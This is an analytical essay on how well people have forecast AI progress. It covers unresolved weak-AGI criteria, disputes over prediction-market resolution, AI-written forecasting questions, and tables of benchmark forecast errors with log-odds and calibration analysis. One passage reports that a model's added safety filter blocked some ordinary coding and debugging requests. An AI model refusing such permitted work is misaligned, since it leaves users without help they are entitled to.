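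Montezuma's Revenge is also awkward because labs have little to gain from spending time on it, as with Angry Birds in the surveys of AI researchers. The 100-hour limit applies to play, so a model may think for any length of time between moves. The criteria don't specify whether a model "learns" the game if it has already read a guide to all 24 rooms.

### Has AI met the weaker question?

The case for resolving the question Yes is that AI seems to meet nearly all the criteria. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. He said GPT-3 had met the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion. He also noted that forecasters expected weakly general AI to arrive later than they had before ChatGPT, which is odd if the abilities already exist.

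People were already making this argument in 2023, before the models that make it persuasive existed. A reader of Leong's post asked why anyone was still forecasting weakly general AI when Microsoft had found "sparks" of general AI in GPT-4. Another reader answered that the question is about its specific criteria, whatever its title suggests.

That answer is still the best argument for No. The criteria require a single system, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 are separate systems. A newer model could surely repeat both results, but nobody has presented a single model that passes all four tests, and no developer has stated that one could. The training-data requirement alone would exclude most candidates. Traders made similar points about Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, and one bet on No because of the game and unified-system requirements. The probability of Yes on that market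 was 29% at one point.

Companies' claims don't establish that Metaculus's criteria have been met. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of general AI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had named a definition or a test. Brockman speaks for a developer, but he did not say that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could meet Metaculus's criteria. For the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from an earlier GPT model. It also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a stronger internal model had found.

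The weaker question is unmet by its written terms, but "not yet weakly general" is hard to defend as a description of what AI can do in a year when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The remaining obstacles mostly concern whether a result would count. A system would need a clean training set, a judged contest that no longer exists, and a developer willing to spend effort on a 1984 video game. A forecaster who said in 2023 that AI would have these abilities by 2025 might have been right or nearly right, but will still lose points.

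### Contracts on the best AI model

Real-money markets on the "best" AI model avoid most of these problems by using a ranking site to decide the winner. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces Polymarket's rules for August 2025. The winner was the company whose model ranked first on Chatbot Arena at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. Visitors to that site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. A ten-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answers about 51.4% of the time. A contract pays the same however large the lead is.

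The site can adjust its scores for style, because voters tend to like long and heavily formatted answers. The August contract used the ranking without this adjustment, while Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* shows a contract that used the adjusted ranking. Two people could therefore bet on the same company having the "best" model and get different results, depending on which ranking their contracts used.

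The August contract broke ties between companies alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. The later rules in *Which company has best AI model end of July* sorted companies by rank, then by unrounded score, and then alphabetically. This makes alphabetical order less likely to decide a contract, but it also replaces the displayed score with the site's method of assigning ranks.

Kalshi has a similar contract for the end of 2026 based on LiveBench, a benchmark site that regularly rewrites its questions to stop models from memorising them. The contract resolves to the company leading the site's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December, regardless of later revisions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, said that in late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94.

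The leader's score of 85.99 was also hard to interpret. US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June. The model returned in July with a new safety filter that also caught some ordinary coding and debugging requests. Some specialists thought the score already reflected the filter, in which case the contract partly measures how cautious a company is.

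Traders paid almost 60 cents for Anthropic's contract, while a panel of eight specialists gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a company for which Kalshi had no contract. If such a company leads, all nine existing contracts become worthless, so on the panel's estimate the full set was worth about 90 cents rather than a dollar. One company without a contract, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that it had trained further, so a rule about who "owns" a model could also cause a dispute.

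### Who decides a dispute

On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody challenges it in time. After repeated challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, and those who hold more get more votes. Voters in the minority can lose part of their stake, which gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to. Reciprocal scoring gave forecasters a similar incentive in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

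In June 2026 a contract on a peace deal with Iran, with $345 million at stake, got stuck in this process. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that the dispute was over the word "permanent", because the rules called for a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement. A month later a lawsuit alleged that people could manipulate how Polymarket establishes the truth, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026). The obvious worry is that someone who holds many tokens could also hold a large position in the market.

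Kalshi applies the contract's terms itself, and traders have no vote. This is quicker and more predictable than a vote, but the exchange has to enforce its wording even when the result looks absurd. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually settles it, although staff can take over, as they did for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Because the stakes are play money, creators can be flexible. Manifold's *AGI When?* describes its criteria as a draft that may change to fit the "spirit of the question". In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which only seven people had traded on, the outcome depends on whether the creator feels comfortable calling the system general AI.

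### Where the ambiguity comes from

The causes of these disputes fall into five groups:

| Cause | Example | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The test changes | LiveBench and LiveCodeBench Pro change their questions; Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| The evaluator or set-up is unclear | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it | Both sides have a valid number |
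| Someone withdraws the category or prize | The Loebner Prize; OpenAI's persuasion rating | The question has no answer |
| Nobody performs the test | Montezuma's Revenge for the weaker general AI question | The question stays open, or resolves No at a deadline |
| The wording and the intention differ | The SAT training-data limit; Polymarket's olympiad contract | A forecaster can be right about events and lose |

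Benchmark changes and disputes between evaluators can bias the record in either direction, but an unperformed test can only delay a Yes. This bias grows as capabilities advance, because a lab that has moved on to research mathematics has less reason to test its models on an old exam. Some forecasts therefore look too early only because nobody had run the required test. The weaker general AI question is the clearest likely example.

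A question can also fall into several groups at once, as the OSWorld question in the AI Digest survey did. Fixing only the first fault someone noticed would not have made that question clear.

### Judges, fallbacks and annulment

A fallback source is the easiest remedy when a website disappears or an organisation stops publishing. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), about the winning score in a contest on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, specified what would happen if the organisers postponed the contest or disqualified the winner. A fallback helps little when nobody runs the test, as with the Loebner criterion.

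Named judges can rule on a result that a question's criteria don't cover. Christiano's concession over the olympiad bet was believable because it went against his own side. A judge with no stake in the outcome needs to be trusted for other reasons. The Manifold question on weakly general AI left the decision to unnamed "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased.

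A committee reduces the effect of one person's mistake. If each of three members independently reaches the right reading with probability *q*, the majority does so with probability

$$q^2(3-2q),$$

which is 90% when *q* is 80%. The Metaculus committees gain less than this, because the author sits on them and chooses the other two, so their views are unlikely to be independent. A larger panel, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute asks to judge whether general AI exists, is harder for one person to sway. Either way, people end up forecasting the judges' opinion as well as the technology.

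Annulling a question is the honest choice when it has no answer, but it discards information, and the loss may not be random. Companies are most likely to rewrite their risk categories when models are changing fast, which is also when forecasts are least accurate. The AI Digest survey nearly lost its worst risk-rating forecast this way. Annulment should therefore be rare, and scoring reports should list the annulled questions with their forecasts.

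Another way to avoid disputed resolutions is to ask whether a company will make a particular claim. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was general AI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved No without difficulty. Such questions are easy to settle, but they mainly measure how companies choose their words. A claim qualified like Brockman's "for me personally" would have made even this resolution arguable.

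### Questions written by AI

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried to prevent ambiguity at the drafting stage. In their system, AI agents that can search the web start from a news article or company report, propose questions and write precise resolution criteria. Other agents then grade each question on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could later find the answer. The system keeps only questions that get the top grade on all three. It drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 starting texts and kept 1,499, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

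The headline estimate is that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. It comes from 100 questions that a professional forecaster resolved by hand, at about 13 minutes each. Three needed annulment. Starting from no prior view of the rate, the estimate is

$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 3.9\%,$$

with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8%. If the AI questions had the same rate, three or fewer annulments in 100 would occur about 4% of the time, so the AI system probably did better on this measure.

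In a second, less favorable check, outside forecasters reviewed 149 questions before the answers were known and rejected 12 of them (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Rejection differs from annulment because a vague question can still end in a clear outcome, but the result suggests that about 4% is the lower end of the share a careful reader would object to. The researchers work for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting.

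The AI agents were good at finding outcomes but often failed to annul questions that had no valid one. They made four errors on the 100 checked questions, and two of those were failures to annul. Over the full set they annulled five questions, when a rate of 3 to 4% would mean roughly 45 to 60. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which broke ties. The three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Failing to annul is a particular problem in disputes like the one over the weaker general AI question, where the main issue is whether any answer is valid.

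The questions were also easier to write than forecasts of general AI. They covered subjects such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, with no category for AI capabilities, and ran for under three months. One of the three annulments occurred because a US government shutdown stopped data collection. If 1% of questions lost their data source every three months, about a quarter would have lost it after seven years, the age the weaker Metaculus question will reach in January 2027. That rate rests on a single event, but longer questions clearly have more time to go wrong. An AI writer in 2020 would not have known that the Loebner Prize was finished.

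Alexander complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria", and proposes asking an AI forecaster directly about whatever one wants to know. That may be enough for a single decision, but it leaves no outcome to score the forecast against, and he thinks AI progress is the subject AI forecasters still do badly on. By his account, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

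## How large the errors were and what explains them

An error of 38 percentage points on MATH and an error of 28 years on a famous mathematics problem have no common unit. For scores and other percentages, the log-odds scale provides one. With *L*(*s*) again standing for the log-odds of *s*, the size of an error is

$$\left|L(\text{result}) - L(\text{forecast})\right|,$$

so an error of 1 means that the forecast odds were wrong by a factor of 2.7. The last column of the table gives this figure wherever both the forecast and the result are percentages.

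| Group | Question | Forecast made | Horizon | Forecast | Result | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | MATH | September 2021 | 9 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low, 1.9 |
| Hypermind crowd | CIFAR-10, adversarial | September 2021 | 9 months | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high, 0.2 |
| Metaculus crowd | MATH | July 2022 | 11 months | 74% | 69.6% | Too high, 0.2 |
| Hypermind crowd | MMLU | July 2022 | 11 months | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low, 0.9 |
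| AI experts, 2022 tournament | MATH | 2022 | Over 2 years | 80% | 94.8% | Too low, 1.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | October 2022 | 33 months | 2.3% chance | Yes | Too low |
| AI researchers | Famous open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | 29 years | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too late |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath | Winter 2024–25 | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | Right |
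| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified | Winter 2024–25 | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | Too high, 0.5 |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench | Winter 2024–25 | 1 year | 62% | 82% | Too low, 1.0 |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies | Winter 2024–25 | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Americans naming technology as top problem | Winter 2024–25 | 1 year | 2% | 0.625% | Too high, 1.2 |
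| Biosecurity experts and superforecasters | AI matches best virology team | Winter 2024–25 | Over 5 years | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late |
| Metaculus crowd | FrontierMath | February 2025 | 10 months | 65.7% | 40.7% | Too high, 1.0 |
| Dario Amodei | Share of code that AI writes | March 2025 | 3–6 months | 90% | About 20–40% in most businesses | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | 3 months | 85% | 74.5% | Too high, 0.7 |
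| LEAP experts | FrontierMath | 2025 | 5 years | 75% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low, 1.7 so far |
| 77 forecasters | Novices who complete laboratory tasks with AI | Late 2025 | A few months | 27% | 5.2% | Too high, 1.9 |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | December 2025 | 1 year | 14% | 53% by end of 2025 | Too low, 1.9 so far |

Ten forecasts in the table were too low or too late and eight were too high, which shows little tendency either way. Adding OSWorld, MMLU in 2022 and the tournament's other benchmarks would tip the count further towards too low. The sizes of the errors differ more, with a median of 1.6 for benchmark scores forecast too low and 0.5 for those forecast too high. The large errors among forecasts that were too high, on the laboratory trial and on public concern, were about how people use AI or what they think of it. The laboratory error is as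 large as the well-known one on MATH, although it rests on four successes among 77 people.

All five forecasts with horizons of more than a year were too low or too late. This is weaker evidence about long-range forecasting than it seems, since four of the five questions have an answer only because AI reached the milestone early. MATH in 2024 is the only long-range case here that ran to its scheduled date.

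### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. By his account, superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated that progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

For most of his questions, he compared the LEAP groups' central forecasts with the latest results. He also included the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, *AI 2027*, and his own forecasts. The superforecasters' caution was clearest on revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

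In March 2025, Todd published the figures he expected for the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now judges about three of them on track and three or four too slow. Of his five formal forecasts on the LEAP panel, three had outcomes within his stated interval and two were much too low.

The timing of the review favours Todd's conclusion, though, because many of the forecasts ran to the end of December 2026 and he graded them in October, when only those that were too low could already have been proved wrong. The only forecast he suspects was too high, his own of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, was still open. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by the time of the review, and he says there has been none. Ranking forecasters by how much AI progress they expected does not take this success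 into account.

The company leaders are the hardest group to compare with the others, because they never answered the panel's questions. Todd's rule that their "six months" means six to 18 months summarizes their remarks, and people remember the striking ones. *2025 in AI predictions* looked at predictions about 2025 made over the previous three years and found that most overestimated AI. It also warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

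Which group forecast more accurately, superforecasters or experts, has varied by question. The experts did better on AI in the 2022 tournament, and the superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' date for eight-hour software tasks was earlier than the experts' and nearer to what the trend implied. Todd is therefore right that superforecasters expected the least progress in their earlier forecasts, but this was no longer true by 2026. The public's position at the bottom looks more stable, since it was the most cautious group on the software question too.

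### Percentage points and straight lines

Todd blames some of his error on reading benchmark scores as plain percentages. He hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, while going from 10% to 12% is much smaller. On the log-odds scale, the three steps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

FrontierMath shows what difference this makes. The best score was 2.0% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Treat these as a year apart, and the gain is

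$$L(0.407) - L(0.020) = -0.38 + 3.89 \approx 3.52.$$

Nine more months at that pace, to September 2026, give

$$L(s) = -0.38 + 0.75 \times 3.52 = 2.26, \qquad s \approx 91\%.$$

The actual score was 94%. Continuing the trend in percentage points, at 38.7 points a year, would have given a forecast of 70%. The LEAP experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 is close to what the same method would have given for nine months into 2026.

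This calculation was made in hindsight, and its agreement with the result is partly luck. Counting 13 months between the two scores, the time from the opening of the AI Digest survey to the end of 2025, lowers the forecast to 89%. The choice of starting score matters far more, since a line from o3's 24% through 40.7% reaches only 55% by September. A forecaster in January 2026 had no way to know which line to draw. The scores also came from different evaluators and different versions of the benchmark. The 3-point gap between 91% and 94% is 0.5 in log-odds, about the same as the AI Digest respondents' error on SWE-bench Verified.

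On SWE-bench Verified the same method overshoots. The best score that counted was 62% in December 2024, and it was 74.5% in mid-2025. That is a gain of 0.58 in about half a year. Another half-year at that pace gives

$$L(s) = 1.07 + 0.58 = 1.65, \qquad s \approx 84\%,$$

against a result of 80.9%. A straight line in percentage points would have done worse, at 87%. Using OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 as the start instead gives 77%, which is too low by about as much.

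Carry the line on to September 2026, this time from 55.0% in late 2024 and 80.9% a year later, and it also reaches 91%. That is a doubtful number, since it is higher than the 87% that all the models in Epoch AI's runs had solved between them. The log-odds scale assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If the true ceiling is *c*, the natural quantity to extrapolate is

$$\ln\frac{s}{c-s},$$

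and with *c* at 90% the forecast for the end of 2025 falls from 84% to 82%. But forecasters seldom know *c* in advance. On FrontierMath it may have moved in the forecaster's favour, since correcting faulty problems lets a good model score on them.

Reading scores on the wrong scale is a real mistake, and Todd says he made it, but it explains only some of the errors in the table. People who think in percentage points should forecast too little progress when a benchmark starts near zero and too much when it starts near the top. MATH in 2021, LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. MMLU doesn't, because the score had already reached 67.5% when the Hypermind crowd made its second forecast, and the forecast was still far too low. The February 2025 Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath doesn't fit either, since it started from 24% and came out 25 points too high.

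### Old figures, old trends and slow change

A forecaster can extrapolate perfectly from the wrong place. Outdated starting figures account for part of the AI Digest survey's errors on Cybench and revenue. Epoch AI's reading of the respondents' explanations points to a further problem with revenue. Many of them were assuming growth of two to three times a year. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure gives only

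$$3 \times 6.4 = 19.2 \text{ billion dollars},$$

while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. On SWE-bench Verified the starting figure was too high, and so were the forecasts. Errors of this kind can therefore go either way. But when a quantity is rising fast, a figure a few months old is nearly always too small, which gives them a lean towards forecasts that are too low.

Todd also attributes the errors to people expecting progress to return to an older trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. He says he had also given too little weight to a further speed-up, and that his forecasts improved after he corrected himself at the end of 2025.

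The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecasts implied a sharp slowdown, which fits this explanation well. But the explanation can't account for the 2021 MATH forecasts, because the benchmark was new and had no faster recent trend to doubt. Expecting a slowdown isn't always a mistake. Steinhardt's 2022 calculation for MATH assumed one and came within two points of the result.

Superforecasters may also have expected slow change because they made their reputations on political questions, where the best forecast is often that little will happen. Expecting little change suited much of the 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that assuming no change beat individual forecasters there. The same expectation would also help on the laboratory trial, where AI made little difference, and on climate technology, where the superforecasters' error was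 smaller than the experts'.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a simple lack of information about AI would produce the same low forecasts as the habit, and nobody has separated the two. Many of the superforecasters in 2022 seem not to have heard of Minerva. By spring 2026 they had revised their forecasts a good deal, which suggests that evidence could change whatever had held them back.

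### Which tests people choose to forecast

Companies train for the benchmarks they advertise, and SWE-bench Verified is the best example. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts it first in new model announcements, and that some people have the job of raising the score. In the AI Digest survey, though, the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified. The largest underestimate was on Cybench, a test that many respondents expected companies to say little about. If forecasters had generally overlooked training for advertised benchmarks, scores should instead have beaten forecasts by the most on the best-known tests.

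The olympiad also fits this explanation poorly because its problems are new every year. A company can train a model for olympiad mathematics in general, but not for the specific questions on the next exam.

Training for tests may better explain why forecasts of real-world use erred in the opposite direction. A model that has practised exam-like tasks can score far above expectations and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. It thinks the 2025 survey mostly supports him, except on revenue, which seems to have exceeded even the optimists' forecasts. It also suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were poor because people had little good data to extrapolate from.

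The choice of benchmark also explains some of the errors. A question about a test on which every model scores 98% is uninteresting, so organisers choose tests that models still fail. These tests are often new, so the selection favours benchmarks whose scores are about to make an early jump, as MATH's did in 2022. LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath fit the same pattern.

If much of the underestimation came from selecting tests on which models scored low, forecasts of a broad index should be less biased, because the index wasn't selected that way. The Metaculus forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index for April 2026 was slightly too high, which is consistent with this explanation, but one forecast over a few months is weak evidence.

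### A million other forecasts

People may underestimate everything new, or AI may be a special case. A *PNAS* study by Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University offers some evidence. It analysed 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years. According to its abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were highly calibrated overall.

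The forecasts were calibrated early on. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports calibration at a stage "when information is scarce and uncertainty remains high", and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that it was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate after that, mostly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

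The finer analysis found lasting errors in some subjects. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving war, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. Forecasters therefore generally expect too much of technology, but they underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks.

The two findings are compatible. A yes/no contract on technology usually depends on whether something happens by a date, and a product or a decision can be late for many reasons. A benchmark question is about how high a score will go, and any of a dozen companies can raise it. On Metaculus's own AI questions, the crowd overestimated chips and paper counts but underestimated scores. The technology category is also much wider than AI, so the million forecasts could be too optimistic about technology overall and too pessimistic about language models.

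Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard. In a sport with no draws, a market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score separates the two qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability. If *n*ₖ forecasts say *p*ₖ, a share *o*ₖ of those events happen, and *ō* is the share of all *N* events that happen, then

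$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The sum on the left is the calibration error. The middle sum measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and a larger value lowers the score. The last term depends only on the events. Decker's sports market has zero in both sums, so its score equals the last term, 0.25.

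The formula also shows why forecasts can be well calibrated across twelve subjects but poorly calibrated on one of them. Errors in forecasts of elections and wars have different causes, so they tend to cancel out. A much better AI model makes the forecasts for many benchmarks too low at once, but this barely changes an average that mostly covers other subjects.

### Too narrow as well as too low

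A forecast can be centred on the wrong value, claim too much certainty, or both. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) urged readers to write down their predictions because many people he spoke to were very confident about where AI was going, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years before. Without a record, it is hard for people to remember what they once thought impossible, or what they thought would be easy but still hasn't happened.

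The pattern of misses can help distinguish forecasts that were centred too low from forecasts whose intervals were too narrow. If a forecaster's intervals have the right width for the amount of luck involved but are centred one standard deviation too low, an 80% interval will contain the result only about 60% of the time, and nearly all the misses will be on the high side. If the centre is right but the intervals are too narrow, the misses will fall on both sides.

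The errors of the 2021 Hypermind crowd seem to have had a mixture of causes. Two of the four results were above the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the results independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament were overconfident in the other direction, on the questions where they had expected too much.

The AI Digest respondents did much better, with intervals of about the right width. This may be partly because most of them answered just after o3 had beaten most people's expectations, which could have made them less confident in the precision of their own forecasts.

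For benchmark questions, putting more probability on high scores tends to correct both faults. A forecaster who had the right median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 would still have needed a wide range to include the score of 94% nine months later.

### How few independent tests there have been

The table's 19 rows amount to fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood make a similar point about models that forecast US presidential elections. These models predict dozens of states at once, but their errors are correlated across states, so each election adds few effective observations, and elections happen only every four years.

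For *n* outcomes with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information about the average error is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying level of capability. It gives no figure. If *ρ* were 0.6, the five benchmarks would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. A hundred such benchmarks would be worth 1.7, and no number of them could be worth more than

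$$\frac{1}{\rho} = \frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.67.$$

Adding tests to the same year therefore helps very little.

A ranking of groups can reflect how fast AI advanced that year. Suppose one group always expects more progress than another. If AI advances faster than both expected, the more optimistic group wins on nearly every question, and its lead looks like a long run of successes, but if AI advances more slowly than both expected, the more optimistic group loses on nearly every question.

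Expecting fast progress has made forecasters more accurate in some periods but not in others. It gave no advantage in the AI Digest survey, because the 2025 results were close to the middle of the forecasts. A year later, a forecaster equally optimistic about FrontierMath would have been much more accurate than the LEAP experts. The 18 months Todd covers include this later period, so the most cautious groups come last.

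Since 2021 there have been perhaps four or five distinct surprises of this sort, including Minerva, GPT-4, o3 and the mathematics results of autumn 2026. That is a very small sample for ranking superforecasters, experts and company leaders. A few questions that resolve in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of how they rank than another twenty benchmarks scored in 2026.
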